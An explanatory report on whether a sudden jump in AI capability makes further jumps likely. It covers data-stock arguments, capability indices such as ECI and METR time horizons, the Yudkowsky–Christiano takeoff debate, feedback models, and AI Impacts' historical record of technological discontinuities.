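# Does a sudden jump in AI capability imply another? Discontinuous progress and the limits of finite data

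## What is the question, and what must one know to follow it?

The measured abilities of artificial intelligence have mostly risen fairly steadily. Occasionally, though, a new system brings a *jump*, a rise clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. Forecasters reason in two opposite ways about whether one jump makes another more likely.

Some people argue that because AI capability has jumped once, it will jump again. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually strong at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, worried less about the model's hacking ability than about the pace of progress, and asked whether the model was a temporary boost or "the start of a faster trend in AI progress". The question is reasonable because whatever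 produced the jump (a better method, a larger budget, or AI tools that speed up their makers' research) probably still exists afterwards and could produce another.

Others reply that AI jumped by using up a stock, so it will not jump again. By this stock they usually mean good material made by people, such as books, papers, code and worked solutions. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* states the strongest form of this view: "If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now." The essay's main example is programming. On this account, models became good at code because public repositories hold a large fraction of all the code anyone has written, along with its revisions and the arguments over them. Models lag in science, where researchers publish the finished paper but seldom record the failed experiments behind it.

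Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scale brought increasing returns: as developers enlarged models and their training, each enlargement bought more ability than the last.
2. Those returns depended on abundant, good human data.
3. That data is running out.
4. So a further jump needs either *superhuman data*, meaning training data that shows better performance than the best humans can show, or a new method of learning.

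The argument can fail in several places. If returns to scale never increased, there is no burst of progress for data to explain. If the gains came mainly from better designs or more computing power, a shortage of text would not end them. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a model cannot do better than the best examples people can give it, a *human-quality ceiling*. Even if every premise holds, we learn only what the next jump requires, not when it will happen, since a new method could turn up next month or in twenty years.

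### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Three English words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). At each position, the model produces its probabilities, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability.

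*Loss* is the model's average error at this task, and lower is better. For each of the N tokens, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and then averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log *p*(actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 (in natural logarithms). At one in two, the loss would be 0.69. Loss depends on the text as well as the model, so it is a poor way to compare models trained on different text collections. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* ruled it out for that reason, since it paired the published model recipes of different years with the public text collections of different years.

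Three quantities go into pretraining. Model size is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable internal numbers. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Data is the number of tokens. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-2 (2019) trained on 4 billion tokens and GPT-4 (2023) on almost 13 trillion, more than two thousand times the text of the English Wikipedia. Computing power is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. A larger model does more arithmetic on every token, so the total grows with both size and data. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates loss to all three. The argument about stocks depends on the fact that developers can buy more chips and build larger models but have to find human writing.

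A pretrained model can continue text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request with a good reply or a software bug with its fix. People once wrote most of these examples, but other models now write many of them. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that machine-written examples are worth having if either the writing model works from a reliable document, which keeps its output varied and accurate, or somebody can check the output, for instance by keeping only the bug fixes that pass the program's tests. This makes premise 2 somewhat less precise, because "human data" may now mean text that a model wrote from human text.

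In *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check identifies the successful attempts, and training makes attempts like those more likely. People must supply the task and the check, but not the solution. Developers relied on this stage to build *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer and which appeared in late 2024. This training seems to let models exceed the human-quality ceiling, but that remains in dispute. The essay on data treats it mostly as a way to unlock a skill once, after which developers can pass the skill to other models by training them on the first model's output.

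Reinforcement learning also shows that the finite stock need not be text. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* contains a forecast that a period of fast progress would slow once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable fraction of computing spending. That share can grow very quickly from almost nothing, but it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### How researchers measure capability

The data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score. Benchmarks rank models fairly well but are poor at measuring how far apart they are. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* says that a model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better. Benchmarks also stop registering progress once the leading models score near 100%.

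The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is an attempt to get around both troubles. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its statistical core, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Wherever the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which of the two is harder, and with enough such overlaps every model and every benchmark finds a place on one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* lays out, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

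expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and at 150 it should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point gain in capability therefore raises the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so the jump would look much larger to someone who watched only ARC-AGI.

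The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Because Epoch AI fits all the results together, new results can slightly change the ECI scores even of models that nobody has retested. The fit doesn't use release dates, so if ECI rises faster in some period, the rise comes from benchmark scores and not from an assumption about time.

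Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which uses the same method but hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The internal and public sets have few models and benchmarks in common, and the company warns that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

The other measure that matters is the *time horizon*, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Here the difficulty of a task comes from a human with a clock. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research. The shortest take seconds (which of four files is a shell script?) and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length, *t*. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times,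 with every attempt marked as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

The fitted number *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half at *t* = *h*. The same curve yields an 80% horizon, which is shorter, by a factor of four to six in the original data.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often misread it as the time the model works. That human lacks long experience with the particular job. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

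The two measures differ in what a model must do to score higher. According to the forum post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a higher ECI roughly requires progress on several benchmarks that are hard for other models, whereas a longer horizon requires more consistent success at longer coding tasks.

### Why a jump needs a measure and a trend line

Researchers infer a jump by choosing a measure, fitting a trend to the earlier models, and calculating the gap between the new model and the trend line. The choice of measure and the choice of trend can each create a jump or hide one.

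Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software version of the index, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these subject-specific indices can show a one-off jump but cannot show whether one subject is improving faster than another over the long run, because the method rescales each index to rise at the general pace.

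The units of measurement pose a deeper problem. Analysts plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line and equal distances represent equal multiples. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes far more.

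ECI is supposed to do better, and Epoch AI says that a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis rejects this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He compares ECI with IQ, where he says the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Both have a point, because the formula guarantees that ten ECI points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but it can't show whether they correspond to equal amounts of anything one cares about.

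A score can also rise because developers trained on tasks that resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, stress that this, unlike leaking the answers, is not malpractice. It still distorts comparisons between models, including some used to claim that a new ability appeared suddenly.

As for the trend line, the simplest case is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *y* is the measure and *t* is now the date. A break at date *t*₀ adds two terms to everything afterwards:

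*y* = *a* + *bt* + *s* + *c*(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *s* is a shift in level and *c* a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and ranked them by how well they predicted later AI models when fitted to earlier ones. Anthropic used a simpler test for Mythos Preview. It fitted two straight lines to its own models' AECI scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It had to choose where the second line should begin, and the three starting points it tried gave noticeably different ratios.

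Measurement error also makes jumps harder to identify, because it affects individual models' horizons more than the overall trend. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often leaves a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that an error in those timings as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all models' horizons together, so the gap between two neighbouring models is more certain than either model's horizon. This probably helps least at the top of the range, where few tasks are long enough to test the newest models. In *Task-Completion Time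 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use.

Four patterns can lie behind a jump or follow it:

- A *step* is a jump after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level (*s* is positive, *c* is zero).
- A *faster trend* is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, with or without a step at its start (*c* is positive).
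- A *pull-forward* is a jump that brings later gains forward, after which progress falls back to the old trend line.
- *Feedback* is AI capability speeding up the research that produces more AI capability; METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which it squeezes many years of progress into months.

When a surprising model first comes out, only one point lies above the trend line, and it fits all four patterns. Those who expect another jump are assuming a faster trend, feedback, or at least a supply of further steps. Those who think the jump used up a stock expect either a single step or a pull-forward followed by a slow stretch.

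## Why might one jump foretell another?

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement about jumps in AI to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, while Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became the main defender of the view that progress would be continuous. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He and Yudkowsky then debated the question in online chats, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), and continued the discussion with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (Christiano,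 Cotra and Yudkowsky).

They were mostly arguing about one enormous jump, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Whether jumps come in series is a different question, and some of the best arguments for the enormous jump, if they work at all, support exactly one jump.

### A missing component

A machine may do almost nothing until someone adds the last part. Yudkowsky's favourite example is a nuclear reactor, in which each fission causes on average *k* further fissions. Two reactors with nearly identical designs could have *k* = 0.999 and *k* = 1.001. If each starts with a million fissions, then after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 fissions in the latest generation and the second has about 22 billion.

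Yudkowsky rejects the inference that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights has 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. He suggests that no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. He also imagines an AI system that starts working only when someone tells its builders about a particular training trick.

Christiano agrees that this happens constantly to individual projects. He denies that it happens much at the frontier, because the leading projects have already picked the low-hanging fruit. There is an economic argument behind this, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains with guns. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, and the best existing gun managed 100. Manufacturers would happily spend almost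 a hundred times as much to get past the threshold. They would therefore get there early, with an absurdly expensive gun, and value for money would barely jump. (Bullet speed might well jump, which is awkward if bullet speed is what you were plotting.)

Yudkowsky replies that the worse version can exist without mattering. Somebody did have an almost-critical reactor before the first critical one, but only an hour before. Continuity is easy to find at a fine enough scale, so the dispute is over whether the worse version arrives years or hours ahead.

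The argument for continuous progress is stronger than the argument for sudden jumps wherever many people are trying hard to improve a technology. Even *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, which defends the possibility of an undiscovered and much more powerful kind of AI, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Its counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, both of which someone could have made many years sooner. But hardly anyone was investing heavily in suitcases, so these examples seem like weak support for a surprise in AI.

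Even if a lab did find a missing component, the pure version of the argument would not lead us to expect a second jump. Another jump would need another missing component, and we would have learned little about whether one exists. The short post *Discontinuous paths* suggests that copying a human brain into a computer could produce an abrupt jump because engineers would be "stealing" a finished design. That jump would not imply another either, because they could steal the design only once.

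One jump may still foretell another, because the first version of a new method is usually crude and its inventors may have large improvements left to make. Go is an example. Christiano estimates that Go programs had gained about one stone of strength a year since 1980 (Christiano and colleagues). A stone is the unit players use for handicaps. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was 4 or 5 stones better than the programs of 2012, which is close to the old trend. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, then added about 8 more.

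Christiano also did the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale based on who beats whom. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At the old pace of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about 5, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered his estimate to "probably 10 years" to account for extra hardware and measurements that favored AlphaZero.

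The famous victory was the smaller surprise, and anyone who assumed that one jump ruled out another would have been badly wrong. Christiano attributes the big gain to a large lab taking over from individual programmers in Go, which had previously attracted very little investment. This is a decent reason to expect a second jump soon after a new method appears in a neglected area, but a much weaker reason to expect a third, because the same game can't go through that change twice.

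### The short distance from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky returns most often to evidence from biology. Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently by evolutionary standards, and natural selection can't add many genes in that time. Yet Yudkowsky says chimps have at least 95% of the "brain tech" and nowhere near 10% of the environmental impact. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals, but turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. So some small change to a mind must be able to open up a huge number of skills at once, and AI developers might stumble on a similar one.

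His 2008 post *Surprised by Brains* makes fun of people who would have extrapolated past this event. A character who prides himself on bold forecasts predicts that a billion years from then, brains might be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

Christiano has a good answer to this. Evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction, and technological skill hardly affected either. A quality that isn't being optimised for can change very fast as a side effect of something else. AI companies optimise directly for usefulness, so they should find somewhat useful systems before very useful ones. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, in which case the individual human brain is a smaller leap than it looks.

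Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change with enormous effects, so such changes exist. I think he's right that a jump is possible, but the example is little evidence about whether a well-funded search would pass through the intermediate stages first. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer, ends with only a small update towards a very fast takeoff.

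The two also disagree about what the small change was. Christiano guesses that it was mostly brain size, or the number of neurons. Yudkowsky objects that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than we can. He concludes that hominids had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having. Cotra points out that elephants have fewer synapses than we do. Christiano notes that brain size has grown at an accelerating rate among both primates and birds, which suggests that the acceleration began well before humans.

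If Yudkowsky is right about a threshold between chimps and humans, then evolution provides only one jump, not a series. Christiano's gradual account comes closer to a series, since it describes an acceleration over millions of years, but its steps are small. The best hominid evidence for repeated jumps comes from after the biological change, when humans began to produce their own food and later invented writing and science. Each innovation made others easier, but that is a feedback effect, which needs a separate argument.

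### Many insights of uneven size

Perhaps no single component matters that much, and progress is a sum of separate discoveries, some of them big. The fewer and larger the discoveries, the more progress would vary from year to year. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year because of an average of *n* discoveries a year, all of equal size and arriving at random. The yearly gain then has a standard deviation of 14/√*n* points. A gain 6 points above trend would be very unlikely with a hundred small discoveries a year, when the standard deviation is 1.4 points, but unremarkable with four larger ones, when it is 7 points.

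This is close to the distinction Christiano and colleagues draw between "innovation" and "industry". Christiano sees deep learning as an industry, in which thousands of people make small improvements that average out. Yudkowsky replies that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry with one.

If progress is lumpy, we should expect several jumps, but they won't cluster. When jumps arrive at random, a big discovery in April doesn't make one in May any more likely, though it does change our estimate of how often big discoveries happen. AI Impacts accepts this reasoning. The group found none of the arguments for a jump near AGI convincing, but said it would think more such jumps likely if recent AI progress included even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had seriously tried to improve.

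AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happen in one advance, and the ones it calls rare are larger than about ten years. A six-point jump, when the earlier rate is 14 points a year, equals about five months of progress. The low historical base rate of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about the jumps AI forecasters now argue over, which are more than twenty times smaller.

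### Feedback

The first jump helps to *cause* the next only if there is feedback. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recast the issue as one of returns on reinvestment, or how much extra intelligence results from putting intelligence back into the work. He asked each side to write down its curve for these returns, so that historical evidence could be used to refute it.

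In a crude model of AI speeding up AI research, each point of capability gained leads to *r* further points. A jump of 6 points then brings 6*r* more, then 6*r*², and so on, for a total of 6/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below one. At *r* = 0.5 the jump eventually grows to 12 points, and at *r* = 0.9 it grows to 60. If *r* is one or more, the total grows without limit. So when feedback is weak (*r* below one), one jump does foretell another, but each is smaller than the one before and they shrink toward zero.

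Christiano expects AI to eventually speed up its own development strongly, but he doesn't expect a jump when this feedback begins. In his sketch, AI output doubles every year while people drive the research. Then AI takes over, and the next doublings take six months, three months, and so on. (Those intervals add up to one year, so some physical limit must break the pattern.) AI takes over the research when it becomes about as fast as the humans, because if it were already much faster, it would have taken over sooner. The takeover therefore changes the rate of progress without causing a jump in the level of AI output.

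Yudkowsky doubts that "as fast as the humans" means anything, since nobody can measure the speed of AI research: "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are everywhere but very rarely run fast or far enough to dominate. Most jumps can also be explained without feedback, which can itself begin without a jump. This report later considers how strong the loop is in today's AI labs.

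### What a jump is evidence for

In this example, a new model lands 6 points above the trend line of the index that rises by 14 points a year. The table gives the level each pattern predicts, measured from just before the jump. For pull-forward, I assume no progress until the old trend line catches up. For feedback, I assume the pace starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year, which is an arbitrary choice.

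| Time after the jump | Pull-forward | Step | Doubled trend | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| 3 months | +6 | +9.5 | +13 | +9.8 |
| 6 months | +7 | +13 | +20 | +14.4 |
| 1 year | +14 | +20 | +34 | +26.2 |
| 2 years | +28 | +34 | +62 | +66.6 |

After a year the patterns are far apart. Pull-forward is back on the old line at +14, the step is still 6 points above that line, and the doubled trend has added 28 points to the initial 6. Feedback looks like a step at first but overtakes the doubled trend before the end of the second year. Its gap over the old line grows from 6 points to 12 after one year and 39 after two, and would pass 100 in the third.

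But people want an answer when the next model comes out, perhaps three months later. Suppose that models scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the next one scores +9.5, exactly on the step line. That result favours a step by only 2 to 1 over either pull-forward or a doubled trend. It does not distinguish a step from feedback.

If four models, one every three months, all fall on the step line, the odds favor a step over pull-forward by about 800 to 1 and over a doubled trend by hundreds of millions to 1. They favor a step over feedback by only about 17 to 1. All these odds are too high, because they assume the models' errors are independent, while real models share benchmarks, methods and sometimes a developer.

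Release timing and the choice of trend line can also mislead us. Christiano expected the usefulness of AI coding tools to rise smoothly, with step sizes that depend on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something". A company that skips two small releases and ships one large one will produce a jump on the public graph with no change in its research. If the rate of progress doubles, each new model beats the old trend by more than the last, so someone who never refits the line will report repeated jumps where refitting would show a single change in slope.

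### Why the cause matters

One surprise can be useful evidence without settling a disagreement. In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano set out the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave the event an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Yudkowsky won. Since he had thought the event about twice as likely, the result should double the odds on his view relative to Christiano's. Someone who started at 10 to 1 against Yudkowsky should therefore still be at 5 to 1 against.

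The same arithmetic applies to jumps. A forecaster might think the world is one of four kinds. The numbers in the table's first two columns of figures and in its last column are made up for illustration.

| Kind of world | Probability beforehand | Chance of a jump this year | Probability after one jump | Chance of another next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth progress, rare flukes | 60% | 5% | 22% | 5% |
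| One missing component | 20% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Many uneven insights | 15% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Feedback | 5% | 40% | 15% | 70% |

Multiplying the first two columns of figures and adding the products gives a 13.5% chance of a jump in the first year. If a jump occurs, the worlds where jumps are more likely gain probability and the others lose it, which raises the chance of another jump in the following year to 23%. On these numbers, one jump makes another more likely, but a second jump in the following year is still less likely than not. If that year passes without one, the chance for the year after drops to 16%.

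Suppose instead that the forecaster learns *why* the first jump happened. If a missing component explains it, the chance of another falls to 5%, below the 13.5% chance before the first jump. If the cause was one insight among many, the chance is 30%, and if it was feedback, 70%.

The result also depends heavily on the prior probability the forecaster gives to feedback. If that prior is lowered from 5% to 1%, with the difference moved to the smooth world, the chance of a second jump is 16%. If it is raised to 20%, the chance is 39%. Two people who agree on a new model's score can therefore reasonably disagree by a factor of more than two about the chance of another jump.

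## What does the history of technology show?

Forecasters can base their estimates on how often other technologies jumped, and how often they jumped again, instead of inventing numbers. From 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, collected cases with both questions in mind. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) mostly concerns how common jumps are, but it also includes the figures needed to work out how often they repeat.

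### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers started with around ninety possible examples of discontinuous progress. Many came from a Facebook question, a Quora question and a bounty (AI Impacts, 2019), and they found others by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They did not finish investigating about fifty. For the rest, they chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and pieced together the historical records.

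They calculated the size of each jump in years:

size = (new record − last record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

Superconductors are the simplest example. These materials carry electricity with no resistance, but only when they are very cold, so progress is measured by the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. That record rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, the 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records a jump of 140 years.

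If a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives at once, the formula counts no jump, because it subtracts the waiting time. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress and called jumps of a hundred years or more "large". A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point clearly broke from it.

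### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 9,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
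| Paris gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

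AI Impacts lists another five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. A further 48 events beat some trend by ten years or more, but those trends were too short or irregular for that to be very surprising.

The project's pages differ on the number of trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) begins with 37 but calculates its statistics from 38. The main page also gives 38, and AI Impacts kept that number in the March 2021 update, so it is the one to use. The project counts 88 jumps from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times because it broke three slightly different height records that the researchers tracked.

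Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Penicillin did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis, and there was none in the energy of particle accelerators or the capacity of transatlantic cables. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

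### How often did another jump follow?

AI Impacts published the counts needed to answer this.

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of jumping trends that jumped again | 70% | 67% | 25% | 17% |

The answer is 70% or 17%, depending on what counts as a jump. The 70% is probably too high, because a trend that fits no simple curve will repeatedly exceed any line a researcher draws through it, as the tonnage of Royal Navy warships did eleven times. The 25% for robust jumps may be too low, because after a big jump nobody knows where the trend should go next, so the following jump has no regular trend to break. For this reason, Grace did not count the second great pyramid as a robust jump, although it was nearly 50% taller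 than the first.

If the 20 robust jumps had fallen at random on the 38 trends, about 22 trends would have none, 12 would have one and 4 would have two or more, according to the Poisson distribution. The actual numbers are 22, 12 and 4. The match is partly luck, because the trends overlap and cover periods of very different lengths. Still, it gives no sign that a robust jump makes another more likely in the same trend.

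The result is different when all 88 jumps are counted. If they were scattered at random, only about 4 trends would have no jump, but 18 had none. Some trends are evidently much more prone to jumps than others, so a first jump does raise the odds of another, even if it doesn't cause it.

After a sudden jump in a technology, the next one usually took a long time to come. AI Impacts' case studies date 34 jumps since 1800 in eleven trends: altitude, bridge spans, the tallest structure, passenger and message speed across the Atlantic, superconductors, slowed light, light intensity, explosives, airspeed and ship size. In 10 of the 34 cases, another jump in the same trend followed within ten years. In 5 cases it took between 10 and 25 years, and in 8 it took longer. The other 11 jumps had no successor in the data, though some series stop soon after the last jump. The median wait among the 23 jumps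 with a successor was 15 years.

### The same method or a new one?

A second jump can come from improving whatever caused the first, or from something else. This table compares some successive jumps, with each jump's size in years in brackets.

| Trend | Earlier jump | Next jump | Wait | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of structures | Djoser, 2650 BC (9,000) | Meidum, 2610 BC (1,000) | 40 years | same |
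| Height of structures | Washington Monument, 1884 (106) | Eiffel Tower, 1889 (10,000) | 5 years | new |
| Altitude | Balloon, 1784 (1,032) | Balloon, 1803 (1,693) | 19 years | same |
| Altitude | Balloon, 1803 (1,693) | Paris gun, 1918 (227) | 115 years | new |
| Altitude | Paris gun, 1918 (227) | V-2 rocket, 1942 (120) | 24 years | new |
| Altitude | V-2 rocket, 1942 (120) | V-2 rocket, 1944 (11) | 2 years | same |
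| Message speed | Telegraph cable, 1858 (2,085) | Telegraph cable, 1866 (1,335) | 8 years | same |
| Weapon speed | Bomber, 1919 (351) | Airliner, 1938 (19) | 19 years | same |
| Weapon speed | Airliner, 1945 (25) | Missile, 1957 (500) | 12 years | new |
| Superconductors | LaBaCuO4, 1986 (26) | YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 (140) | 1 year | same |

Four of the six repeat jumps that came from the same method were smaller than the jump before. The exceptions were the second balloon record and the second superconductor, where people had only just begun to explore the method. Repeat jumps from the same method also mostly came sooner than those from a new method. Those from a new method took 5 to 115 years, and nobody could have predicted their dates from the earlier jump.

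The pyramids are an example of a method that produced rapid progress and then stopped producing any. The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Djoser's pyramid then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century Egyptian builders had reached 146.5 metres with the fifth record-breaking pyramid in a row. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, almost four thousand years later.

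Altitude records are the best evidence for repeated jumps, although the early data are thin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) found no records between balloon flights to 4,000 metres in 1784 and 7,280 metres in 1803, but its search wasn't thorough. Even if balloonists gained that height evenly between those dates, each year would have added as much height as about 85 years at the earlier rate. In the First World War, Germany's Paris gun sent shells 42 kilometres up. The V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometres in 1942 and twice that height two years later.

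One of these jumps helped cause the next. The Treaty of Versailles banned the Paris gun, and the German army became interested in rockets as a replacement. The link was through demand, since the improvement in guns contributed nothing to rocket design. Another possible link is that the Great Eastern, the exceptionally large ship in the table of ten, later laid the second telegraph cable. Grace doubts that this mattered much, since another ship had laid the first.

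The two cables are an example of a method whose first version barely worked. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Most of the eight-year delay before the next working cable came from a lack of support, so the timing of the second jump depended on when the project's leader, Cyrus Field, could raise money again.

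The record for transatlantic speed, by contrast, jumped without any sudden improvement in aeroplanes. They got faster year by year, but their speed didn't count towards the record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gains entered the record at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, which, as Grace points out, anyone plotting the speed and range of rockets could have predicted.

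### What usually came after

A first jump was followed by a faster trend at least as often as by a second jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed fairly sharply, and in 14 of them, out of the 20 trends that jumped, a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick look at the data, but infers that someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress.

Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2's record in 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. The data, which end in 1976, show no further jump. The brightness of artificial light had been improving by about half a percent a year until 1943, when a flash device reached a level roughly a thousand years ahead of the trend. Brightness then improved by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years, mainly because of lasers, but without another jump.

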